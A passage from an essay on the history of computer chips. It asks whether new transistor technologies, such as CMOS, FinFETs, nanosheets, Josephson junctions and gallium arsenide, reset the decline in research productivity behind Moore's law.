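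The fault rates are invented, but they match Moore's numbers. He estimated that cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965, and he expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth. The formula gives a twentieth if C stays the same, and would give Moore's tenth if each chip cost twice as much to make.

The formula leaves out the testing that factories do before packaging, which saves them from wasting packages on bad chips. If the package costs nine times as much as the silicon, the cheapest chip has about twice as many components as the formula gives, and a yield of only 12 per cent. Its component count still grows in proportion as faults become rarer. Real factories did have yields this low. In figures from the 1970s that Slomovic reproduces, 14 per cent of the chips in a new product reached the packaging stage, compared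 with 32 per cent in a mature one.

Moore extrapolated a yearly doubling to predict 65,000 components per chip by 1975. His line ran through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But he expected the trend to continue because no law of nature prevented higher yields. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. He added that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area, which engineers later worked out in detail as Dennard scaling.

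The forecast was nearly right. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) counted 32,000 components on the most complex chip of 1975, one doubling short of the forecast after ten years. He attributed about half of the progress to larger chips and finer lines, and the rest to what he called cleverness, such as wasting less space between components. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that lines had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which alone allows 25 times as many components in the same area.

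### Whether research became more productive

When the first chips appeared, the number of parts that anyone could reliably join together was approaching a limit, but the discrete transistor itself had not stalled. *Micro and Macro*, a chapter of a history of semiconductors, counts four American companies selling transistors in 1951 and at least 30 in 1960, when their sales came to about $300 million. *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* has transistor computers lasting until 1970, five years after computers with integrated circuits arrived. Hoerni and Last felt that Fairchild's marketing department opposed chips because they would compete with the company's transistors.

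This handover fits Kurzweil's idea of research pressure better than the earlier ones do. The armed services saw the wiring problem and spent tens of millions of dollars on it. But most of the traceable money went to designs that lost, and Hoerni's contribution began as a way to keep dust off a transistor.

The planar process also improved separate transistors, since Fairchild's first planar product was one. While chips were still mainly a military product, contractors buying 50,000 or more paid $1.50 to $1.75 for each transistor inside a chip and between 7.5 cents and $2 for a separate one, so better silicon alone did not make chips a bargain. The chip's advantage was that every separate transistor needs its own package and joints. Moore noted that packages already cost far more than the silicon inside them, and only a chip could spread that cost over more and more components.

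The integrated circuit was at first much more expensive than the technology it challenged, so it brought no immediate drop in price. Its price then fell faster, as one would expect of a new technology with many easy problems left to solve. It fell from more than $100 to about a dollar in some four years, halving roughly every seven months, although the early prices probably reflect buyers' desperation as much as costs.

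The first steps were also cheap. Fairchild's scientists built their mask-making camera around three lenses from a San Francisco camera shop. The Air Force's contract with Texas Instruments cost less than a twentieth as much as the micromodule programme. When Moore and Noyce founded Intel in 1968, a typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000.

None of this measures research effort across the industry, and Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips begin only in 1971. Sales are a rough substitute. According to Slomovic, American semiconductor shipments rose from $542 million in 1960 to $1,337 million in 1970, about 2.5-fold, partly because of inflation. If research spending grew in proportion to sales, research effort rose 2.5-fold at most in that decade, while components per chip doubled roughly ten times. Research productivity would still have declined, because the doublings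 came no faster as effort grew. But they came every year, twice as often as after 1975, and from a much smaller industry.

Component counts make the new technology look better than it is, because a separate transistor counts as one component however good it is. Prices don't isolate the effect of research, because they also fall as manufacturers gain experience. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit fell by 32 per cent each time total output doubled. Ten doublings would cut the price to about 2 per cent of its starting level, partly through moving assembly to countries with lower wages. Koomey and colleagues' efficiency figures also show no burst of progress in whole computers to match the one in chips.

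A reset is still the most natural interpretation of progress in the chips themselves. Hand assembly had limited how far the cost of each component could fall. The planar process removed that limit, and engineers could repeatedly reduce defects, make finer lines, use larger wafers, and tighten layouts without inventing a new device. Some of these improvements did run out. By 1975, Moore saw no more space to save in the densest memory chips, and he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two.

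## CMOS transistors from the replacement of bipolar circuits to gate-all-around designs

The first integrated circuits used bipolar transistors, as did the fastest computers for nearly thirty years afterwards. Almost all processors now use metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, in an arrangement called CMOS. MOS transistors switch by a different physical mechanism but are made by the same planar process, so the change falls somewhere between a new paradigm and a sub-paradigm. Since about 2003, manufacturers have also changed the materials and shape of the MOS transistor several times, because shrinking alone no longer improved it enough. These changes kept chips improving, but there is little sign that they made research more productive.

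### From bipolar logic to CMOS

In a MOS transistor, an electrode called the gate lies on a thin layer of oxide above the silicon. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the silicon surface, forming a conducting channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. The oxide keeps current out of the gate, whereas a bipolar transistor needs a steady current into its base to stay on.

Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng made the first MOS transistor at Bell Labs in 1959, before any integrated circuit was on sale. By 1964, Etiemble reports, MOS chips were denser and cheaper to make than bipolar ones. But they were slower. Intel's 4004, a MOS chip from 1971, had a clock speed of 750 kilohertz. The Cray-1, a bipolar supercomputer launched in 1975, ran at 80 megahertz, over a hundred times as fast.

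The Cray-1 used emitter-coupled logic (ECL), the fastest kind of bipolar circuit. Each ECL circuit contains a current source that never switches off, and the inputs only steer the current down one of two paths. Steering is quick because no transistor has to recover from being fully on, but the circuit draws as much current when idle as when working. The Cray-1's main logic chip held two of these circuits.

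Early MOS chips also drew standing current. Each logic circuit had one transistor that stayed on permanently and acted as a resistor, so current flowed whenever the switching transistor was on. CMOS replaced the resistor with a second switch of the opposite type. One of the pair conducts when the input is high and the other when it is low, so the supply has no open path to ground except for a moment during each change. The power that a chip uses is then

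P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gates and wires hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each cycle. In the early CMOS circuits, an idle transistor used almost nothing.

Bipolar logic had hit a power limit by then if the measure is density, but not by every measure. Etiemble considers power the main reason for the change to CMOS and thinks the standing current is enough to explain it. The number of circuits on a bipolar chip depended on how much heat designers could remove. Shrinking the transistors did not help much, because a silicon bipolar transistor needs about 0.7 volts to turn on, whatever its size.

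Bipolar chips had not reached a limit on speed when CMOS replaced them, and *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* describes them as still evolving, though slowly. Emitter-coupled logic (ECL), a type of bipolar circuit, lasted longest in supercomputers because it was fast and could drive the long wires between chips. The ability to drive those wires mattered less once a whole processor fitted on one chip and most signals stayed on it. Some manufacturers used bipolar transistors to drive the wires and CMOS for the logic, but combining the two processes was expensive. They stopped doing this for digital chips when MOS transistors became strong enough to drive the wires themselves.

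By Bell's dates, computers built from CMOS microprocessors displaced bipolar minicomputers in about 1990 and mainframes in about 1995. The MOS transistor was then over thirty years old. In the meantime, MOS chips had sold to buyers who did not need the speed of a Cray. Intel developed the 4004 for a desk calculator, and home computers with MOS processors sold in the tens of millions. Large markets could thus pay for the development of CMOS long before it could compete with the fastest bipolar machines.

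### Dennard scaling

A MOS transistor also gets better when it gets smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how much better, provided that the voltage shrinks along with the dimensions. The industry usually shrank its transistors to 0.7 times their previous length with each new generation of manufacturing, called a node. The consequences follow one from another:

1. Length and width both become 0.7 of what they were, so the area is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Twice as many transistors fit on a chip.
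2. The designer lowers the voltage to 0.7 as well. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and so does the speed of the electrons.
3. Electrons moving at the same speed cross the shorter channel in 0.7 of the time. The clock can run 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast.
4. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the oxide, which also shrinks to 0.7. It becomes 0.49/0.7 = 0.7.
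5. Power is proportional to C × V² × f, which gives 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49.

At each node, a transistor's power and area both halved, so power per unit of area stayed constant. Designers could use twice as many transistors, running about 40 per cent faster, for the same heat. In CMOS, unlike bipolar logic, research on the single problem of printing smaller features therefore improved density, speed and energy use together.

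Etiemble calls the years up to 2003 the "free lunch". Between Intel's 386 processor of the mid-1980s and its Pentium 4 of 2003, the length of the transistor's channel shrank by a factor of 11, the clock became 200 times faster, and performance on a standard benchmark rose 1,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years.

Power per unit of area, however, was rising well before Dennard scaling ended. By Dennard's rule, a channel 11 times shorter allows a clock 11 times faster. Much of the remaining 18-fold increase in clock speed came from splitting each instruction into shorter steps, so that a signal passed through fewer switches per cycle. The extra cycles used more power, and manufacturers often lowered the voltage by less than the rule required.

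### Why leakage ended it

Dennard's rule covers only the power used in switching and assumes that a transistor passes no current when it is off, but real transistors always leak a little. A transistor turns on at a certain gate voltage, called the threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls at best tenfold for each 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage. This limit depends on temperature and does not improve as the transistor shrinks.

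To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers also have to lower its threshold voltage. If a new node multiplies a threshold of 0.3 volts by 0.7, reducing it to 0.21 volts, the transistor leaks about 30 times as much. After one more node, it leaks over 300 times as much as at the start. For decades the leakage was so small that such increases did not matter. Etiemble dates the start of the problem to the 90-nanometre node, which reached production in about 2003. A second leak appeared at about the same time, because the oxide under the gate was now only about five atoms thick and electrons tunnelled through it.

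In response, manufacturers almost stopped lowering the voltage. But with V constant, the product in step 5 becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before on half the area, so power per unit of area doubles with every node. Even if the designer holds the clock speed constant, power per unit of area still rises by a factor of 1.4.

That is why clock speeds stopped rising much. They were 3 gigahertz in 2008 and 5 to 6 gigahertz in 2022, although Etiemble estimates that the transistors of 2022 could have supported tens of gigahertz. Designers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Intel's rule of thumb is that a core's performance grows with the square root of its area, while its power consumption grows in proportion to its area. Four small cores with the same total area as one large core can therefore do twice as much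 work for the same power, if the program can be divided among them.

### Strained silicon, high-k metal gates and FinFETs

With the voltage stuck, designers needed another way to make transistors carry more current. Stretching a silicon crystal slightly lets electrons move through it more easily, and squeezing it does the same for the positive charges that carry current in p-type transistors. Intel brought this strained silicon into production in 2003 at its 90-nanometre node, and said it increased current by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Manufacturers increased the strain at later nodes, but too much strain causes defects in the crystal.

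The next change was to the oxide. The gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance between the gate and the silicon. A material with a higher dielectric constant (k) gives the same capacitance in a thicker layer, which far fewer electrons can cross. In 2007, at its 45-nanometre node, Intel adopted a hafnium-based insulator and replaced the silicon gate with a metal one, because silicon worked poorly with the new insulator. Intel reported over ten times less leakage through the gate and over 20 per cent faster switching than at the previous node, though the speed gain includes any contribution from shrinking the transistors.

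Leakage between source and drain remained. As the channel gets shorter, the drain's voltage reaches further under the gate, and current leaks through silicon too far below the surface for the gate to stop it. The FinFET, which Intel introduced in 2011, raises the channel into a thin fin and wraps the gate around three sides of it. According to Etiemble, Intel's version cut leakage by a factor of ten.

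A designer can spend such a gain by lowering the threshold until the leakage is back where it was. At 60 to 90 millivolts for each factor of ten, that allows a cut of less than a tenth of a volt, or about what a single node of Dennard scaling would have required in the example above. After that the same problem returns. But the FinFET also made it possible to go on shrinking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, used FinFETs down to its 3-nanometre node. (Node names long ago stopped matching any physical dimension.)

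*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, compares several FinFET nodes. Over the three generations from 12 to 3 nanometres, a transistor's area fell to 14 per cent of its starting value, its delay to 45 per cent and its power to 43 per cent. Three steps of Dennard scaling would have reduced them to about 12, 34 and 12 per cent. Area and delay shrank nearly as much as Dennard scaling predicts, but power fell much less. With all transistors active, a 3-nanometre chip would draw about three times as much power as a 12-nanometre chip of the same size.

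A finished wafer became 2.6 times as expensive over the same three generations, but the cost per transistor halved because each wafer held so many more transistors. Almost all of that saving came by the 5-nanometre node, and the step to 3 nanometres cut the cost per transistor by only another 4 per cent. For buyers who care about price-performance, the benefit of that step came almost entirely from the gains in speed and power.

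*Defying Moore* also models how much faster an AI chip of fixed size would run at 3 nanometres than at 12. It finds a speedup of at most 2.9 times for typical work, compared with the factor of eight expected from three doublings. This is a limited measure of transistor progress because the model holds the supply of data from memory constant. For work limited only by arithmetic, the same model gives a factor of 14.5.

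### Gate-all-around transistors and backside power

The gate of a FinFET doesn't cover the bottom of the fin, and current leaked more easily there as channels got shorter. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of flat ribbons, or nanosheets, and surrounds each on all four sides with gate material. This reduces leakage, so the transistor can work at a lower voltage. Stacking the ribbons also lets the transistor carry more current in a smaller area. Samsung began producing such transistors in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025.

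Chips normally carry power and signals through the same layers of metal above the transistors. As those wires get thinner, their resistance rises and the voltage drops before it reaches the transistors. Intel's 18A process uses backside power delivery, which moves the power wires to the back of the wafer and connects them to the front through tiny vertical holes. In a technology brief, Intel (2026) reports that this reduces the worst voltage drops about tenfold and makes blocks of circuitry 6 to 11 per cent smaller. It also lets Intel simplify the lowest signal layers on the front, which offsets part of the cost.

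Intel changed the transistor and the power wiring together, so the brief's overall comparison can't separate their effects. In an earlier brief, Intel (2025) attributes up to 4 per cent more performance at the same power to backside power alone. TSMC's A16 process provides a second estimate, because it adds backside power to N2P, an existing nanosheet process, while keeping its gate density. In *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, published on the Korean news site iNews24, 황 (2026) reports 8 to 10 per cent more speed at the same power. TSMC's gain may be larger partly because its power contacts run straight to each transistor's source and drain, but the two companies also start from different baselines.

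For comparison, an ordinary shrink under Dennard's rule at an unchanged clock speed would cut the energy for each switching event to 0.7 × 0.49, or 34 per cent, of its previous value.

| Step | Speed | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dennard shrink (calculated) | +43%, with power per transistor halved | −66% | +104% |
| Intel 3 to Intel 18A (nanosheets and backside power) | +18% at the same power | −38% | +30% |
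| TSMC N2P to A16 (backside power) | +8 to 10% at the same power | −15 to 20% | +8 to 10% |
| TSMC N2 to A14 (second-generation nanosheets) | +10 to 15% at the same power | −25 to 30% | nearly +20% |

The lower three rows are the manufacturers' own figures or targets and are probably somewhat optimistic. Even so, the two inventions in 18A together brought smaller gains than a single routine shrink would have under Dennard's rule. Intel calls its new transistor the most significant since the FinFET, which may well be true, but the gains available have become much smaller.

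### Production in late 2026

Intel already sells chips made on 18A, including Panther Lake and Xeon 6+ (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production*, 2026). In June, Intel (2026) announced that an improved version, 18A-P, had entered risk production, the stage just before mass production. 18A-P is 9 per cent faster at the same power but no denser. In late October, Intel's chief executive still expected to launch it by the end of the year (Sean, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, 2026).

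TSMC began mass production of N2, its first nanosheet process, in the last quarter of 2025. N2 brought in 8 per cent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 per cent in the second, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Most of the rest came from FinFET processes.

The status of A16 is less clear. TSMC scheduled mass production for the fourth quarter of 2026, but Sean observes that the company did not say on its 15 October earnings call that production had started. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects some AI accelerators, but not phones, to use backside power.

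In November 2026 TSMC told customers that its design tools for A14, the next full node, were ready. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) puts mass production in the second half of 2028. Two variants should follow in 2029, including A12, which adds backside power. Later plans include stacking the two transistors of a CMOS pair.

Simulated gains tend to be larger than those achieved in production. In 2021 IBM and Samsung announced a vertical transistor that, in their simulations, used up to 85 per cent less power than a FinFET at the same frequency. Five years later, Intel and TSMC both use horizontal nanosheets in their leading processes, with the smaller gains shown in the table.

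New processes also take longer to develop. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology such as A14, building the factories and reaching full output now takes five to seven years. The company raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but most of that pays for capacity rather than research, so it isn't a good measure of research effort.

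### Whether any of these changes made research more productive

Bloom and colleagues found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but only eightfold by their narrow count, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010.

The industry-wide total is a much better guide than Intel's research alone, which increased by a factor of 347. Most of that increase reflects Intel's own growth, since it was a new company at the start, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.

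Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. Bloom and colleagues test how much this matters by raising research effort to the power of three quarters, which turns an 18-fold rise into a roughly ninefold one. The fall in productivity is then smaller but still large.

However, the calculation can't isolate the effect of any particular invention. Bloom and colleagues hold the growth of transistor counts constant at 35 per cent a year, so a burst of progress after 2007 or 2011 would not appear in their figures. Detecting one would require combining yearly research spending with yearly measures of chip performance and allowing for the years each invention spent in the laboratory.

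The long-run figures still rule out a large and lasting reset. Strained silicon, high-k gates and the FinFET all entered production before 2014, yet over the period as a whole the industry neither doubled transistor counts faster nor maintained the pace with less research. These inventions did slow the fall in research productivity. Without them, further shrinking would have produced chips that leaked too much current to be worth buying, and research on shrinking would have gained very little. Bloom and colleagues' figures already include the effects of these inventions, and they imply that each doubling took 1.14 times as much research effort as the one before.

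The earlier change from bipolar logic to CMOS is a better candidate for a reset, since Dennard scaling let one line of research improve density, speed and energy efficiency together. Transistor counts miss the gains in speed and energy. Measures of energy efficiency should show them, but in the series that Koomey and colleagues compiled, efficiency doubled about as fast from 1963 to 1981, when bipolar logic still ran most large computers, as over the whole period from 1946 to 2009. Because research effort was rising, research productivity measured this way probably fell even while CMOS took over. CMOS kept efficiency improving at the old pace for decades after bipolar chips had become too hot to pack more densely.

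Progress in density has slowed since 2014, when Bloom and colleagues' data end. If A14 arrives on time, almost three years after N2 and with nearly 20 per cent more density, density will have grown by about 6 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues' figure of 35 per cent a year is for transistors per chip rather than per unit of area, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. Unless research effort has fallen steeply since 2014, which nobody suggests, research productivity in shrinking transistors has dropped further.

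The best evidence that a sub-paradigm can raise research productivity comes from SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports TSMC's figures for the increase in SRAM bits per unit area between nodes. Density rose 6 per cent from N5 to N3E, which both use FinFETs, and 11 per cent from N3E to N2, which introduced nanosheets. TSMC expects a further 28 per cent from N2 to A14. That works out to about 2 per cent a year, then 5, then nearly 9. Research effort would have had to more than quadruple for research productivity not to rise, which seems unlikely in so few years. But the last step is still a forecast, and SRAM had almost stopped shrinking, so even a small improvement is a large proportional increase in the rate.

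## Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide as failed replacements for silicon

Between 1964 and 1983, IBM tried to build a computer from superconducting metal switches, called Josephson junctions, instead of silicon ones. Seymour Cray, who designed the CDC 6600 and the Cray-1, later staked a company on gallium arsenide, a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon. Both kinds of switch were faster than the silicon switches of their day, but neither project sold a computer. Silicon switches kept improving during development, which eliminated most of the alternatives' expected advantage.

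### The Josephson junction as a switch

Some metals lose all electrical resistance within a few degrees of absolute zero. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge, worked out what happens when a very thin insulator interrupts such a superconductor. Pairs of electrons can tunnel through the insulator, so a current flows without any voltage to drive it. Two equations describe the junction:

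I = I₀ × sin φ

V = (Φ₀ / 2π) × (rate of change of φ)

Here I is the current, V is the voltage, and φ is the difference in phase between the electrons' quantum waves on the two sides. I₀ is the critical current, the most that can cross without resistance, and Φ₀ is a physical constant called the flux quantum. While the current stays below I₀, φ settles at a constant value that satisfies the first equation, so the voltage is zero. Above I₀, no value of φ satisfies that equation, because a sine never exceeds 1, so φ keeps changing and a voltage appears.

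In IBM's circuits this voltage was about 3 millivolts. Each gate carried a supply current just below its critical current. A current in a control line above the gate produced a magnetic field, which lowered the critical current and made the gate switch. The supply current then flowed into an output line, which served as the control line for the next gate. A gate with two control lines performed the OR operation.

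The gates latched, meaning that they did not switch back by themselves. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012), in *Superconductivity at IBM*, explain this by comparing the phase to a particle on a washboard. The supply current tilts the board. When the tilt is steep enough, the particle rolls out of its groove, and its momentum carries it over the following grooves even after the tilt decreases. To reset the gates, IBM used an alternating supply, which passed through zero at the end of every clock cycle and let the particle come to rest.

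Josephson gates occasionally failed to reset when their power supply reversed, a fault known as punchthrough. The risk grew exponentially as the reversal got faster. Hayakawa (1986), in *Josephson computer technology*, put the shortest safe reversal at about 600 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). If the reversal takes up a quarter of each cycle, the cycle must last at least 2.4 nanoseconds. IBM's fastest gates switched in 13 picoseconds, so the computer could use little of their speed.

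### The promised speed and power

IBM had already abandoned one superconducting switch, the cryotron, which Dudley Buck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 1955. It switched when the magnetic field of one wire destroyed the superconductivity of another. IBM had about 100 people on the project by the end of 1956, but the metal took so long to change state that some cryotrons were up to 100 times slower than expected. Factories also could not reliably make the thin films for cryotrons, and IBM gave up in early 1965.

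A Josephson junction switches faster than a cryotron because its metal stays superconducting throughout. In 1966, IBM researcher Juri Matisoo, who built his first junctions with unused equipment from the cryotron project, demonstrated switching in less than a nanosecond. His colleague Anacker estimated in *Potential of superconductive josephson tunneling technology for ultrahigh performance memories and processors* (1969) that each operation would use less than 10⁻¹³ joules.

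By 1980, when IBM publicised its Josephson project, the company expected a computer at least ten times as fast as a silicon one and thought 100 times was conceivable. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) recounts Anacker's comparison of two mainframes that would each execute 250 million instructions per second. The mainframe built with the best silicon technology of the time would give off about 20 kilowatts of heat, and the one built with Josephson circuits would give off less than 10 watts.

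This difference mattered mainly because it affected how short the wires could be. Hayakawa attributed more than 40 per cent of a conventional computer's cycle time to signals travelling between its parts. Packing the chips closer together would shorten the wires, but nobody could remove 20 kilowatts from such a small space.

The 10 watts do not include refrigeration. By the laws of thermodynamics, removing one watt of heat at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero takes at least 70 watts at room temperature, and real refrigerators need several hundred or more. The whole machine would therefore have drawn several kilowatts. That might still have been less than a silicon mainframe used, but the saving in electricity would have been far less than 2,000-fold.

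### IBM's project from 1967 to 1983

Matisoo worked alone until 1967, when Anacker formed a group to find out whether a computer could be built from the junctions. From late 1972 the National Security Agency, which wanted a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of the costs. According to the historian Mody (2016), the project peaked in the early 1980s at around 125 people and $20 million a year.

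Estimates of the project's total cost differ. Mody suggests about a quarter of a billion dollars at 2016 prices, enough for roughly five years at the peak rate of spending. De Liso and colleagues quote $300 million. If that is in dollars of the time, it equals 15 years at the peak rate, which looks too high for a project that began with one person.

The first problem was that IBM made its junctions from alloys of lead, a soft metal. The metal expanded and contracted each time a chip warmed to room temperature and cooled again, which could ruin a barrier only a few atoms thick. Hayakawa adds that other metals in the circuit diffused into the lead even in storage. Niobium is much harder, but its oxide gave the junctions too much capacitance, which slowed them down. IBM avoided this by forming small junctions on the edges of niobium films. By mid-1983, a development line at East Fishkill, New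 York, could keep critical currents within 10 to 15 per cent of one another on suitable chips.

Testing was slow. To test the parts together, IBM built a model of the most time-critical path through its planned computer, using three chips mounted on plug-in cards. Engineers tested each chip in liquid helium, assembled the good ones, and cooled the assembly again in a particular way, because any magnetic field trapped in the metal during cooling could upset the gates. After many attempts, the model ran with a cycle of 3.7 nanoseconds, or about 270 megahertz, close to the target of 300. But the fast cache memory was not ready, so the engineers replaced it with a wire that delayed the signal by one nanosecond.

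IBM never got the memory chip for its Josephson computer to work. The chip needed to store 4,000 bits and deliver any of them in one nanosecond. Physics Today reported in 1978 that IBM's Zurich laboratory had made arrays with almost 4,500 junctions and an access time of 7 nanoseconds. The chip also had to combine many kinds of device with very precise timing, and neither Zurich nor the main laboratory in Yorktown Heights found a design that could tolerate the normal variation between junctions.

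Shrinking the circuits would not have solved these problems. A memory cell stored a bit as a current circulating in a superconducting loop that held one flux quantum. The flux is the current multiplied by the loop's inductance. A smaller loop has less inductance, so it needs more current to hold the same flux, but smaller junctions carry less current.

Logic gates had a similar limit. Heat makes junctions switch at random if their critical current is too low, and at the temperature of liquid helium the practical minimum is about 100 microamps. Because the metal fixes the voltage, a gate at that minimum uses the same power however small it gets, so halving its length and width quadruples the heat per unit of area. Silicon MOS transistors avoided this problem while Dennard scaling lasted.

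### Why IBM stopped

In 1980 IBM asked Emerson Pugh, a physicist and manager, to compare Josephson circuits with the bipolar silicon circuits he expected over the next 15 years. His committee concluded that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast at the same power. Sceptics inside IBM read this as a factor of three at most. At the end of that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the Josephson project.

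Joseph Logue, one of the three who disagreed, had helped IBM adopt both transistors and integrated circuits. He thought the project was so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault, and IBM gave him two years to find out. Mody found that veterans of the project generally rejected this criticism, though they agreed that basic choices, such as whether to use lead or niobium, had gone unsettled for a long time.

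A second study by Pugh was less favourable, and IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983. According to Hayakawa, the reasons were the rapid progress of semiconductors and the difficulty of designing the cache. Gallagher and colleagues add punchthrough and thermal noise. They also put the machine's expected advantage over bipolar silicon at about a factor of three at release, and probably less after that. A threefold advantage is only 1.6 doublings, so a delay of a few years could have erased it. Etiemble considers a tenfold improvement the main condition for a new technology to displace an old one.

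Gallagher and colleagues deny that manufacturing was ultimately the limiting factor, and the results from East Fishkill support this view. The gates were as fast as IBM had hoped, with a delay of 13 picoseconds using lines 2.5 micrometres wide. That speed is comparable to silicon CMOS of about 2003. The project failed because fast gates needed equally fast memory and a quick way to reset, and IBM had neither.

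### Presumptive anomaly and the sailing-ship effect

IBM began looking for a replacement for silicon while silicon was still improving quickly. De Liso and colleagues explain this with the historian Edward Constant's idea of a presumptive anomaly, in which people start work on a new technology because they expect the current one to fail under future conditions, even though it works well now. Constant's example is the jet engine. In the 1920s, students of aerodynamics concluded that propellers would stop working properly near the speed of sound, although the fastest aircraft then flew at about half that speed.

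IBM expected heat to stop designers from packing silicon more densely. De Liso and colleagues note that predicting this required no scientific discovery, since any engineer could see that more transistors in the same space would get hotter. They consider the expectation reasonable but thirty-five years too early.

That is a little unfair to IBM, because the bipolar silicon in its mainframes did reach its power limit within about a decade. Both of Pugh's studies compared Josephson circuits with bipolar silicon and seem to have left out CMOS. A Josephson mainframe released in the late 1980s would have had only a few years before it had to compete with CMOS machines. Several veterans of the project stayed at IBM, and one of them, Carl Anderson, helped move its computers from bipolar chips to MOS.

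A challenger can also make the incumbent improve faster. This is called the sailing-ship effect, after the idea that steamships spurred the builders of sailing ships to do better. IBM's announcements gave the chip industry reason to worry, because IBM would no longer need to buy silicon chips if it made its own superconducting ones. De Liso and colleagues nevertheless find no sign of the effect.

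They offer little direct evidence, but what is known about the period supports them. The doubling of component counts slowed after 1975, just as IBM's project was growing. The clearest reaction from other companies was to copy IBM, with AT&T and the computer maker Sperry each running a Josephson project about a tenth the size. A former member of IBM's project said that the company's silicon and Josephson departments competed, which may have had a small, unmeasured effect. But silicon manufacturers hardly needed the threat. Logue remarked that his 125 people were competing with thousands around the world, whose work paid for itself through sales.

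### The Japanese project

Japan's government began its own project in 1981 as part of an effort to build the world's fastest computer. The state's Electrotechnical Laboratory allocated nearly $135 million to the work, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC contributed matching funds.

The Japanese researchers solved several of the problems IBM had faced. They made both sides of the junction from niobium or a niobium compound, which survived temperature changes and allowed them to use etching methods from silicon factories. In one test, the critical currents of 1,024 junctions in a row had a standard deviation of only 1.6 per cent. Hayakawa's group dealt with punchthrough by using two overlapping power supplies, so that one set of gates could reset slowly while the next was working.

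In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a four-bit microprocessor that ran at 1.1 gigahertz, roughly 70 times the clock speed of Intel's 386. Tech Monitor reported that the Electrotechnical Laboratory later claimed a complete computer on four chips, with 26,000 junctions and a speed of a billion instructions per second. However, a four-chip machine has very little memory, and its instructions do less work than a mainframe's.

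Fujitsu also demonstrated a 4,000-bit Josephson memory in 1988, the size IBM had wanted. Gallagher and colleagues point out that by then IBM had a 5,000-bit silicon cache that worked at room temperature with an access time below one nanosecond. The Japanese project ended around 1989 or 1990 with the same conclusion as IBM's, that silicon had progressed too fast for Josephson technology to catch up.

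Measured by switching speed alone, research on Josephson junctions was very productive. The switching delay fell from just under a nanosecond in 1966 to 4.2 picoseconds in a Japanese gate in 1984. That is nearly eight doublings of speed, achieved by teams far smaller than silicon's. The new paradigm did bring the easy early progress that a reset of diminishing returns requires. But the progress was in a part of the computer that was already fast, and it never reached commercial machines. Later researchers turned to superconducting logic that does not latch.

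### Electrons in gallium arsenide

Gallium arsenide, a crystal of gallium and arsenic atoms, works at room temperature, so replacing silicon with it looked like a less drastic change than switching to Josephson junctions. It would have been only a sub-paradigm if engineers could have kept silicon's transistors and manufacturing methods, but they had to give up much of both.

In a weak electric field, electrons travel about six times as fast in pure gallium arsenide as in pure silicon, because they respond to the field as if they were lighter. Forces from the crystal's atoms give an electron an effective mass of about a fifteenth of a free electron's mass in gallium arsenide and about a quarter in silicon, and a lighter particle gains more speed between collisions. In strong fields the advantage shrinks, because electrons then lose energy faster in collisions and, in gallium arsenide, move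 into states where they are heavier. Their top speed in gallium arsenide is only about twice that in silicon. Small transistors have strong fields, so the advantage tends to decline with miniaturisation.

Holes, the gaps left by missing electrons that act as positive charges, move no faster in gallium arsenide than in silicon. In CMOS, holes carry the current in half of the transistors. In silicon, these transistors are roughly three times weaker than same-sized ones that use electrons. In gallium arsenide they are about twenty times weaker, which makes an efficient counterpart of CMOS impractical.

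Gallium arsenide also lacks a good oxide, which both the planar process and the MOS transistor need. Oxidizing it produces a leaky mixture that traps charge at the surface, so a gate on top can barely control the current underneath. Manufacturers instead laid the metal gate directly on the semiconductor. This kind of gate starts to conduct well below one volt, which leaves little room between the voltages for 0 and 1. The common logic circuits also drew current even when idle.

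Gallium arsenide wafers were a further expense. Arsenic escapes from the molten material unless the manufacturer seals it in, and the finished crystals break easily. The wafers were smaller than silicon ones, had more defects and cost many times as much for the same area. By Moore's cost argument, more defects mean that the cost per component is lowest on chips with fewer components. Designers therefore had to spread a processor over many chips, and the wires between them delayed signals.

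### The Cray-3

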